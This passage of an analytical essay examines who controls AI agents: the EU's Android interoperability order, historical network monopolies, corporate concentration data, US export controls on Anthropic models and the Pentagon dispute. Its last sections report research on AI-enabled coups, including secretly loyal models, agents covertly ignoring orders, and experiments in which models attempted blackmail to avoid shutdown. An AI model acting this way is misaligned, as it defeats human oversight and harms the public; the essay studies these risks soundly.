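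The European Union is running a modern test of this condition. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival AI assistants equal access to features of Android phones (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in an app. Scott Morton (2026) explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that before the order, Android let only one assistant at a time hold the default role that opens up data from a user's apps, and Google kept important tools for acting inside apps exclusive to its own assistant, Gemini.

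The order covers eleven features. Google must let any app use six of them, including access to microphone, camera and screen data, according to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026). For the other five, which include operating apps through simulated taps, it may require rivals to get certified, either by Google or by an approved independent body. *Keeping the Gate*, a legal commentary, concludes that the final decision gave Google back some of the control that the April draft had taken away. The draft had also set a January 2027 deadline for many of the features, whereas users will now start to see changes in July.

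Google has a legitimate security concern. Bologa cites a researcher who told ChatGPT only to "continue" and found that it had sent emails from the researcher's account. A rival assistant with access to everything on a phone could do more harm. But Google also gains if certification is slow or expensive, just as AT&T gained from the ten cents it added to each connected call. The order requires Google's own services to meet the same eligibility conditions, a useful safeguard that the 1913 offer lacked. Google has appealed, and its draft access terms are due on February 1, 2027.

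Even if the terms are fair, the order applies only to Android phones in the EU. It doesn't require Apple to open iPhones or Amazon to admit anyone's shopping agent.

### Buyers who supply themselves

Town power systems and rural cooperatives show that buyers can build what private companies won't sell them on acceptable terms. But the cooperatives had federal loans and faced little competition for their members.

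Suppose 300 bakeries together rented servers for €3,000 a month and ran an open-weight model on them. Each would pay €10 a month, plus its share of the technicians' wages. This arrangement is feasible, but AI companies already want the bakeries' business and sell cheap subscriptions, so the bakeries have less reason to organise than farmers without electricity had. They would also depend on others for chips and a way to reach suppliers, much as most electric cooperatives bought their power from someone else.

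Organised buyers can strengthen a monopoly, as newspapers did when their Associated Press allied with Western Union. A large retailers' association could make a similar deal with one AI agent company and leave small shops out.

### The timing of law, and crashes

Early laws have not reliably worked better than late ones. The 1887 railroad act came before the bankruptcies of 1893 but was too weak to stop the consolidation that followed. The 1935 holding-company act and the 1984 break-up of AT&T came long after consolidation and still dispersed ownership, because they took assets away from the companies that controlled them. Late action does not help rivals that have already closed, such as Standard Oil's competitors and Netscape.

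Scott Morton argues for acting early on AI because authorities in Europe and the United States spent more than a decade trying to restrain Google in search, largely without success. Europe is still trying. In July 2026, a week after the Android order, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restrictions in its app store, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

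Crashes don't have one predictable effect on ownership either. After the Panic of 1893, bankers combined failed railroads into larger systems. The collapse of Insull's utility companies in 1932 helped discredit holding companies, and Congress soon broke them up. These cases suggest that a crash makes ownership easier to change, while the law and the available buyers determine who gets the assets. Nobody can know in advance how a crash would change the ownership of AI agents.

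### Must AI follow earlier digital markets?

Search engines, app stores and operating systems all ended up with one or two dominant owners. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that there is no reason to assume AI will too. The DMA is the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets rules in advance for large platforms and is behind the Android order.

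ICLE argues that network effects are weaker for AI models than for marketplaces. User data also matters less than it did in search, because developers can train on smaller, better datasets and on synthetic data, which computers generate. And since people use AI for so many purposes, one company is unlikely to lead in all of them. ICLE reasons that if existing giants could easily turn their data and users into control of AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had little chance of competing.

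The newcomers' success is good evidence that the model market was open to them, but weaker evidence that it will stay open, since several search engines also competed before Google won. ICLE also underestimates the established companies when it places Amazon largely outside the foundation model market, because Amazon makes Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

Scott Morton accepts that competition among AI services is strong now, arguably stronger than it was among search engines when Google first signed exclusive contracts. But she is concerned about access through phones, because most people carry only one, and an assistant that works badly on it can't easily reach them another way. If Google's assistant gets most of the use, it may also learn from more interactions and improve faster. She doubts that rivals shut out this way could catch up before the market tipped.

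The two arguments are partly about different layers, since models can have weak network effects while phones, shops and payment systems remain bottlenecks. The two sides do disagree about how much usage data will improve agents, and whether waiting would do more damage than a badly designed rule. ICLE accepts that agents could become new gateways, and that waiting too long might make their position hard to challenge. The DMA is poorly prepared for that outcome, because it covers Google's assistant through Android but doesn't cover a stand-alone agent from OpenAI or Anthropic unless it fits one of the law's existing categories.

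### How agents differ from the older networks

Agents, unlike railroads, can be copied, which makes open-weight models harder to buy up after a crash. But copying also helps large owners. AT&T had to hire operators and string wires as it grew, while an AI company with enough chips can start another 10,000 agents almost immediately. Copying therefore spreads ownership of a model only where other people can get chips to run it.

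Agents also improve within months, much faster than the older technologies did. The Android order will take almost a year and a half from the start of proceedings to the first changes on users' phones, which is quick for a regulator. By then people may use agents differently, and some of the eleven features may matter less. Fast improvement can also end a company's dominance before regulators reach a decision, though Google's search engine stayed dominant in the first years of chatbots.

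Railroads and power companies saw little of their customers' business, but an agent's developer may see more, such as which task saved a bakery the most money. If the developer can charge different customers different prices, it could take more of their gains than a railroad could.

The least familiar difference is that AI agents could read and write for the people who restrain their owners. The reporters, commission staff and judges who restrained the railroads and Western Union needed trains and telegraph wires, but they didn't rely on those companies to do their reading and writing. A regulator that uses one company's agents to examine evidence and draft decisions could come to depend on a company it needs to investigate. Agents might also help a small regulator read records that a nineteenth-century commission had too few staff to examine. Past networks offer little evidence about which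 effect will be stronger.

### What seven cases can't prove

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, but the history here covers only seven technologies: railroads, telegraphs, electric power, telephones, transistors, computers and the internet. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, however carefully we read them. The cases also aren't fully independent, since the transistor came from the telephone monopoly and rules about telephone equipment later helped people get online.

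Several causes usually acted together. MCI's long-distance business, for example, needed cheap microwave equipment, access to AT&T's local lines and a court-backed settlement. Deciding whether a condition held also requires judgement in hindsight. Telegraph companies were connected, but so badly that another historian might count this as a failed connection.

The selection is also biased toward industries that a company came to dominate or in which a government stepped in, because those are the ones people remember. Industries in which thousands of firms adopted a new tool and none took control would be just as relevant to agents, but they are less well known. Most of the examples are American, so American courts, antitrust law and attitudes to public ownership may explain some of what looks like an effect of the technology.

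### A century of data on all companies

Counting every company is one way to reduce the bias towards famous cases. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used annual reports from the US tax authority that group all American corporations by size and give the number of companies in each group and their combined assets, sales or income. The groups rarely end exactly at the largest 1%, so the researchers fitted a curve to estimate values between the group boundaries. Adding up the largest groups gave almost the same results.

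The data run from 1918 to 2018, although the series for assets begins in 1931. From 1931 to 2018, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1% of corporations rose from 70% to 97%, and the share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The top 1%'s share of sales also rose, from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018.

| Sector | Top 1%'s share of assets, 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
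| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Transport, communications and utilities | 82% | 95% | 97% |
| Construction | 42% | 43% | 63% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Concentration in manufacturing changed most before the 1970s, while concentration in services and shops changed most afterwards. The sector that includes railroads, telephones and electricity was already highly concentrated in the 1930s, and its concentration kept rising even though the government broke up the electricity pyramids and AT&T. Those break-ups may still have mattered a great deal, because this measure doesn't show whether a town's power company and its neighbour have the same owner.

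The figures are also far from showing that a few firms hold outsized power. There were about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the "top 1%" grew from roughly 4,600 companies to 58,000. Kwon and colleagues checked that the trend doesn't depend on this growth. In manufacturing, for example, the 100 largest companies' share of assets rose from about 20% in 1909 to over 50% by the 1970s. But they say they are not measuring market power, and profits as a share of sales showed no lasting upward trend over the century.

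Technology is a plausible cause. In an earlier version of the study, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) compared concentration with the share of each industry's investment that went to research and development, computers and software. Across broad sectors, a rise of ten percentage points in that share over twenty years was associated with a rise of about four points in the top 1%'s share of assets, or about 2.7 points after adjusting for trends common to all sectors. In narrower industries, the rise was only about one point, or 0.7 after the same adjustment, and technology spending explained roughly 1% of the variation in how much concentration changed.

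The relationship could also run the other way, since large companies may report more of their technology spending. Kwon and colleagues therefore looked at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble many later ones. Industries with faster growth in such patents generally became more concentrated, which supports the idea that new technology favours large firms. Industries that concentrated more also tended to increase their output faster, as one would expect if large firms were becoming more efficient.

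Their explanation is that new technology often costs a lot to set up but little to scale up. If that is right, the century-long trend applies better to companies that train AI models than to businesses, such as bakeries, that rent agents by the task.

The same researchers found no significant link between economy-wide concentration and either the number of antitrust cases the US Justice Department filed or its antitrust budget. This is some evidence that ordinary enforcement doesn't determine how large firms become. The finding is weak evidence about what a single well-aimed intervention can do, because a case that opens a bottleneck counts the same as one that achieves nothing.

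The trend extends beyond the United States. *Business Concentration around the World*, by Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, covers ten other advanced market economies. In the countries with sales data, the top 1% of firms typically made around 50% of sales in the 1950s and around 80% by the 2010s, while their share of employment stayed at about half. Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms grew mainly by automating. The exception was retail and wholesale, which had less scope to automate and where large firms' share of workers grew along with their share of sales. Agents could change that if they take over the ordering, scheduling and customer service that large retailers still hire people to do.

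In a summary of the American study, Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma warn that the cause of the trend is hard to establish, and they leave open whether AI will continue it. Generative AI might make very large companies easier to manage, or future technology might let many small companies coordinate just as well without a common owner.

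## How states can control agent work they do not own

Governments can give orders to the largest AI companies, so company-level figures alone don't show how concentrated control is. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu finds that leading AI models come from many developers, with a concentration index of about 490 in 2025. Grouping the developers by country raises the index more than tenfold, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The American and Chinese governments therefore have authority over companies whose agents people use all over the world.

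*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how governments can use such a position. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell.

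One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for payments to terrorists. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. No government owned the network. To use a hub like this, a state must have it within reach and also have laws and agencies that let it give the hub's owner orders.

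### Britain's telegraph cables

In the early 1890s, British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea telegraph cables. Most of these companies were private, but the British government subsidised important routes and could censor messages at British stations in wartime. Within hours of declaring war on Germany in August 1914, it sent a cable ship, the Alert, to cut the German cables in the English Channel.

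After Britain cut Germany's cables, Germany had to send its messages over routes that Britain could watch: radio, which anyone could listen to, and the cables of neutral countries. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in a coded telegram, sent partly over an American diplomatic line that ran through Britain. British codebreakers read it, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

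German cruisers also raided British cable stations in the Pacific and Indian Oceans in 1914, but Britain could send messages by other routes. In 1911 a government committee had estimated that an enemy would need to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain. Both sides could damage cables, so Britain's advantage came largely from having more routes.

A government could also monitor the accounts, contracts and correspondence that agents handle. When customers use Anthropic's Fable models, the company keeps their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. That is a sensible reason to keep the data, but a government could demand the records.

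### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued an export-control order requiring the company to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff.

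The order didn't cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's older models kept running.

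In his letter to Anthropic, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick gave the official reason for the export controls, which was that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company for not taking the problem seriously.

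A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Anthropic said that other public models could reproduce the report's results. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites New York Times coverage saying that some of the officials involved later considered the report misleading.

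The legal basis for the order was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied the order to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the model's weights or code. One company sued on June 23. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

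Christakis, a law professor, thinks the government wanted the models offline for everyone but had no law it could quickly use to block Americans' access. If he is right, the government used export controls to get a shutdown it probably couldn't have ordered directly.

On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

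Anthropic promised to give officials early access to important new models, report serious misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had already done some of this for nearly two years. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

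### How allies and customers reacted

Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said more generally that "it is never a good idea to have one option", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Christakis rejects the claim that Europe was the target, since the order took the models away from Americans as well. He is probably right about the motive, but a French bank that relied on Fable 5 would still have lost access to it.

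Firms had to find out where they were using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to check every internal tool, autonomous agent and supplier that might send work to the models. A bakery might not have known that its ordering agent ran on Fable 5. If the agent's developer had set up an older model as a backup, the bakery might have noticed only that the agent made more mistakes. Without a backup, the agent would have stopped working.

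More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's rivals saw an opportunity, and one of them, the Canadian AI company Cohere, received a "huge" number of enquiries, according to Bergen and Nussbaum in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*.

### Evidence that control turns into power

The argument that agent ownership concentrates power depends on owners being able to turn control of a bottleneck into power over those who rely on it. The June order is good evidence that a state can do this to a company. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Within three weeks of the order, it had agreed to work more closely with the government. OpenAI complied without an order. At the government's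 request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

There is much less evidence of power over other countries. The United States showed that it could exclude foreign users, but it doesn't appear to have asked allied governments for anything in return for access. Those governments responded mainly by looking for other suppliers, which would reduce the dependence that the United States could use as leverage later.

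The order also cut off only two new models for eighteen days, which was too narrow and too short to show how much people depended on them. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few firms could have built much around it, and they could go back to older Claude models or use OpenAI's. If the government had cut off every American model for six months, foreign firms might have switched to Chinese or European models with little trouble, or their governments might have made concessions to regain access. We can't tell from this order which is more likely. The controls also ended before the courts could settle whether they were legal.

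Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. Kerry (2026) recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the leaks sent foreign customers looking for alternatives to American technology. The government responded with reforms, but the distrust lasted, and Europe's top court twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. American technology companies still did very well in Europe, so distrust alone may not make customers leave.

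### The Pentagon dispute

In a separate dispute, the government wanted to direct agents' work, which is harder than stopping it. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (the Pentagon), told his staff to require AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and on February 26 it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

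The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that one of them was unlawful retaliation against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which labels Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that the law wasn't meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

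Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost business, and the Pentagon didn't get Claude on its own terms, though it could punish the company. Anthropic's refusal would have given it more power if it had been the only supplier, but the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI in early 2026. The government could also put more pressure on Anthropic than an ordinary customer could, because it could exclude Claude from contractors' military systems as well as its own. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could also have threatened Anthropic's plan to go public.

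The Defense Production Act lets the government tell companies to put defence orders first, but it's unclear whether the government could use the Act to make a developer remove a model's restrictions. If the September ruling stands, the government may not need to, because other developers will know that refusing the Pentagon can be expensive.

### Machines, chips and metals

States can also control agent work through the physical inputs it needs. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019. The United States also had some legal leverage because the machines contain American parts.

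In 2020 American rules also stopped Taiwan's TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, because TSMC's factories used American equipment. The US government owned neither ASML nor TSMC, and both were based abroad. But Taiwan has leverage too, since TSMC dominates advanced packaging and the island produces 92% of leading-edge chips.

China's best-known lever is gallium, a metal used in some chips. According to Akimitsu, China makes about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. In November 2025, during a trade truce, China suspended the ban for about a year.

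Gallium is an extreme case of Akimitsu's point that losing a small input does more harm than paying a higher price for it. The input's share of the product's cost is:

θ = (p × x) / C

Here p is the price of the input, x is the amount needed for one unit of the product, and C is the total cost of that unit. A 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Suppose a part costs $10,000 to make and contains $2 worth of gallium, so θ, gallium's share of the cost, is 0.0002. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the part costs $18 more, or less than 0.2%. But if the maker can't get gallium and has no substitute, it can't make the part.

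An export ban usually works slowly, though, because buyers may have stocks and goods can arrive through third countries. The June order, by contrast, stopped two models within hours. A ban also risks retaliation, since China needs foreign chip-making equipment as much as American manufacturers need Chinese minerals.

China's position depends more on its refineries than on its mines. Gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, which many countries have. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths but processes 90%, and it refines 79% of the world's cobalt, most of which comes from mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Other countries could build refineries, and each new ban gives them another reason to start, but they would need years and probably subsidies.

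### Whether spreading a technology matters more than owning it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by leading a new industry. A common view is that great powers rise by leading a new sector and turning its exceptional profits into power before others catch up. Spreading a technology this way takes decades and depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on having the best laboratories.

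In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals. Ding argues that the United States gained more in the long run because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through industries from sewing machines to cars. In the 1980s Japan did so well in consumer electronics and memory chips that many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms used computers more widely, and the United States stayed ahead.

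If agents follow this pattern, a country whose hospitals, factories and bakeries all use agents well could gain more than the country whose companies own the models. The United States might then have lost more by taking Fable 5 away from its own firms than by losing sales abroad.

Ding mostly explains which economies pull ahead over decades, while Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence mostly explains how one state can hurt another within weeks. Britain's cables fit both accounts. They gave it an advantage over Germany in 1914, but the American economy had already overtaken Britain's by then.

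The two theories have conflicting implications for a country that imports its agents. Ding's theory implies that the country should adopt agents widely, even if foreign companies own them. The chokepoint theory implies that every ministry and factory that adopts them makes a cut-off more damaging. The country can limit that damage by keeping a second supplier ready, but that costs money and the substitute may be worse.

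Ding's historical cases may also be a poor guide to how fast AI will develop and spread. Electric motors took about forty years to supply half the power in American factories. If agents spread within a few years, or if the leading developers use their models to build better ones much faster than rivals can, owning the newest models could matter more than owning the best chemical plants did.

### What Europe and China have done

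Europe was already trying to reduce its dependence before the June order. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. In early June 2026 it launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative to rely less on foreign technology providers and greatly expand data-centre and chip production, according to Axios.

France acted within days of the order. On June 16, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that civil servants would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. He also said that France's domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir. Palantir replied that its contract with the agency, renewed in late 2025 for several years, remained in effect, so the switch may come long after the announcement.

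Switching to Mistral would protect France from another order like the one in June, but Mistral relies heavily on Nvidia's processors, which the US government could also restrict. Making enough chips in Europe will be much harder than switching to Mistral. The EU set a goal of making 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030, but its auditors reported in 2025 that its share was forecast to reach only 11.7%.

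Christakis also warns against giving up American models too soon, because European banks and hospitals need the best available tools to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do.

China has gone further, partly because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. In 2024 it set up a third state chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and Huawei now makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the type of lithography machine that only ASML sells, though it hadn't yet made working chips. Even so, Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI computing power.

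China depends much less on other countries for models. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models of 2025, while American ones released 68. China's government is also working on adoption, which Ding considers more important. In August 2025 it set targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Setting such targets is easier than getting firms to use agents well, and high adoption wouldn't by itself show higher productivity.

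Many smaller countries are also trying to build their own AI. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries, but argues that no country, including the United States and China, can make everything it needs. Carney has proposed that "middle powers" such as Canada, the United Kingdom, EU countries, Japan and South Korea share computing power and use their companies' places in the supply chain as leverage. ASML would give them the most leverage, but withholding its products would take effect far more slowly than an American order to cut off a hosted model.

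## Whether agent labor removes the need for human cooperation

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could punish the company but couldn't make it do the work. Rulers and employers have always had to allow for such refusals because they depend on other people to carry out their orders. If AI agents did the work instead, whoever controlled them might need the cooperation of far fewer people.

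Ordinary machines need workers, who can refuse to run them. In 1894 American railroad companies owned the tracks and engines, but a strike stopped much of the traffic west of Chicago until the federal government sent troops, who could also have refused. A company with enough capable agents would own both the equipment and the labor that runs it.

### What refusal has stopped

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a politician named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Supporters of the elected government called a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days.

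Refusing has less effect when only a few people do it. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. Their departure still alerted the public, and Nixon resigned ten months later. Leaks also tell outsiders what an organisation is doing while they can still object. An AI agent that reads the same files as a clerk will report wrongdoing only if its makers built it to, or if it does something they didn't intend.

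The power to refuse can also do harm. Officials can obstruct an elected government's lawful policies, and soldiers who disobey can overthrow that government. If officials and soldiers lost this power, both good and bad governments would become more effective.

### An office of 1,000 people

Suppose a tax office has 1,000 staff and needs any 600 of them working to function, so 401 refusals would stop it. Once agents do the work of 500 people, it needs only 100 of its staff to cooperate.

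| | Staff | People who must cooperate | Refusals that would stop the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1,000 | 600 | 401 |
| Agents do the work of 500, and everyone keeps their job | 1,000 | 100 | 901 |
| Agents do the work of 500, and 500 people lose their jobs | 500 | 100 | 401 |
| Agents do the work of 600, and 600 people lose their jobs | 400 | 0 | No number is enough |

As a formula:

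refusals needed = N − (W − A) + 1

where N is the number of staff, W is the number whose work the office needs, and A is the number whose work agents do. The formula applies as long as A is smaller than W.

After the layoffs, it still takes 401 refusals to block an order, but that is now four-fifths of the staff instead of two-fifths. Suppose the government orders the office to audit everyone who gave money to an opposition party, but only 30% of staff are willing. Without agents, 300 people would obey, half as many as the office needs, so the order would fail. After the layoffs, 150 of the remaining 500 would obey, enough for the order to succeed, even though staff disliked it just as much. Managers might also choose to keep the most obedient staff.

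The example treats all staff as interchangeable. If only ten people knew how to maintain the agents, those ten could together stop the office's work, and each would be much harder to replace than a clerk had been. Automation could therefore give a few specialists more power while taking it from everyone else. Few real offices are close to this point yet.

### Coups with loyal agents

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use AI to take over a government. Their argument depends on four premises:

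1. People who take power illegally need many others to help them, or at least not to resist.
2. AI agents become able to replace those people in armies, police forces and ministries.
3. A small group gets the agents to obey it instead of the law.
4. Nobody with comparable force discovers this and stops it in time.

80,000 Hours describes several ways to get agents to obey a small group. A head of state could openly have military systems trained to obey the person in office. A company's chief executive could give models a secret loyalty, which those models could pass on when they helped train their successors. A country or company with a large advantage in hacking could take over systems that someone else had built. Researchers have trained hidden objectives into models, but so far these have been basic and easy to detect.

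The history of coups partly undermines the first premise. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. According to 80,000 Hours, small groups like these succeed by persuading or confusing other forces so that they don't intervene. Agents might therefore matter less for seizing the presidential palace than for overcoming people who resist and running the country afterwards, which Kapp couldn't do. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so agents would have to overcome a defence that has been very strong.

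People plotting a coup may not need soldiers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes AI agents inside a government that quietly ignore some orders and follow others for the benefit of one outsider. Nobody would have to seize a building, and it might be hard to say exactly when the government had lost control.

One safeguard would be to build agents that refuse unlawful orders. This could be stronger than human refusal, because a government can usually find some official who will obey, whereas the copies of a model could all refuse at once, though they could also all obey. The safeguard needs independent inspectors who can check how the developer trained a model and whether the government is running the version they tested. It also fails if one person can retrain the model without anyone else's approval.

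Agents would also need to interpret the law. Judges split over whether the Pentagon acted lawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so an agent that received a new kind of order might have no settled answer to follow. Refusing whenever the law was unclear would obstruct a lot of ordinary government, but an agent that obeyed whenever a senior official approved would offer little protection against that official.

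Another objection is that plotters couldn't trust their agents. Arbel and colleagues point to experiments in which models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Someone who had replaced human soldiers with agents would have few people left to stop the agents if they disobeyed. This risk could deter a coup, but only if the plotters took it seriously. It is also a bad safeguard, because agents that might disobey a plotter might disobey an elected government too.

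Rival owners could check one another if their agents were about equally capable. For example, an army could buy agents from three companies so that no company controlled all of them. Competing suppliers are a protection only when dangerous actions need the approval of more than one system and the suppliers' owners don't cooperate with each other. If each system could launch an attack alone, plotters could succeed by corrupting any of three systems, instead of having only one to target. A supplier that was years ahead of the others might also be able to deceive their systems.

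### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also have influence because the systems depend on them. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so people do most of the producing and buying.

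Competition then makes people less necessary, even if no one wants them to lose influence. A company that has employees approve every decision may lose to one that lets agents decide faster, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect agents to have soon, which makes the switch to agents more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to change in three areas. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies gains less from educated, productive citizens. If agents have replaced police and soldiers, there is no longer anyone in those jobs who can refuse to act against their neighbours. And if agents draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to understand, citizens need an agent even to find out what their rights are.

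Problems in one area can weaken safeguards in another. For example, companies that earn more from agents can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour agents. Attempts to help may also create new weaknesses. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on a government that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the problem moves from the economy to the government.

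In the milder outcome, people could live comfortably and still hold elections while having less and less say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In the worse outcome, agents and the organisations that run them could outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this could eventually lead to human extinction. The argument for extinction needs many more steps than the argument that workers would lose bargaining power.

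The most direct objection is that citizens would still have votes, and governments could still tax and use force. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have enough political influence that politicians in many democracies hesitate to cut their pensions. But these countries still need workers, many of whom expect to retire one day, so pensioners are weaker evidence about a country that needs hardly anyone's labor.

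Votes are enough only if the people or agents that enforce the law obey the winner of an election and voters can find out what the government is doing. Hadshar worries that events could move too fast for people to follow, or that powerful groups could confuse the public on purpose. Qureshi's summary of the interview quotes Hadshar as doubting that checks developed over centuries for human speeds will automatically work at AI speeds. A parliament that takes two years to pass a law could be too late even if most of its members wanted to act.

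Widely held shares could protect people's incomes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could still benefit from growth by owning capital even if wages fell close to zero. But in the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares, according to Federal Reserve data. Most people's dividends couldn't replace their wages unless ownership changed a lot. Shares would also need to carry real votes to give people power as well as income.

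In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) questions whether people would accept these changes, arguing that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who see jobs disappearing may organise, vote for new parties or refuse to use AI. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

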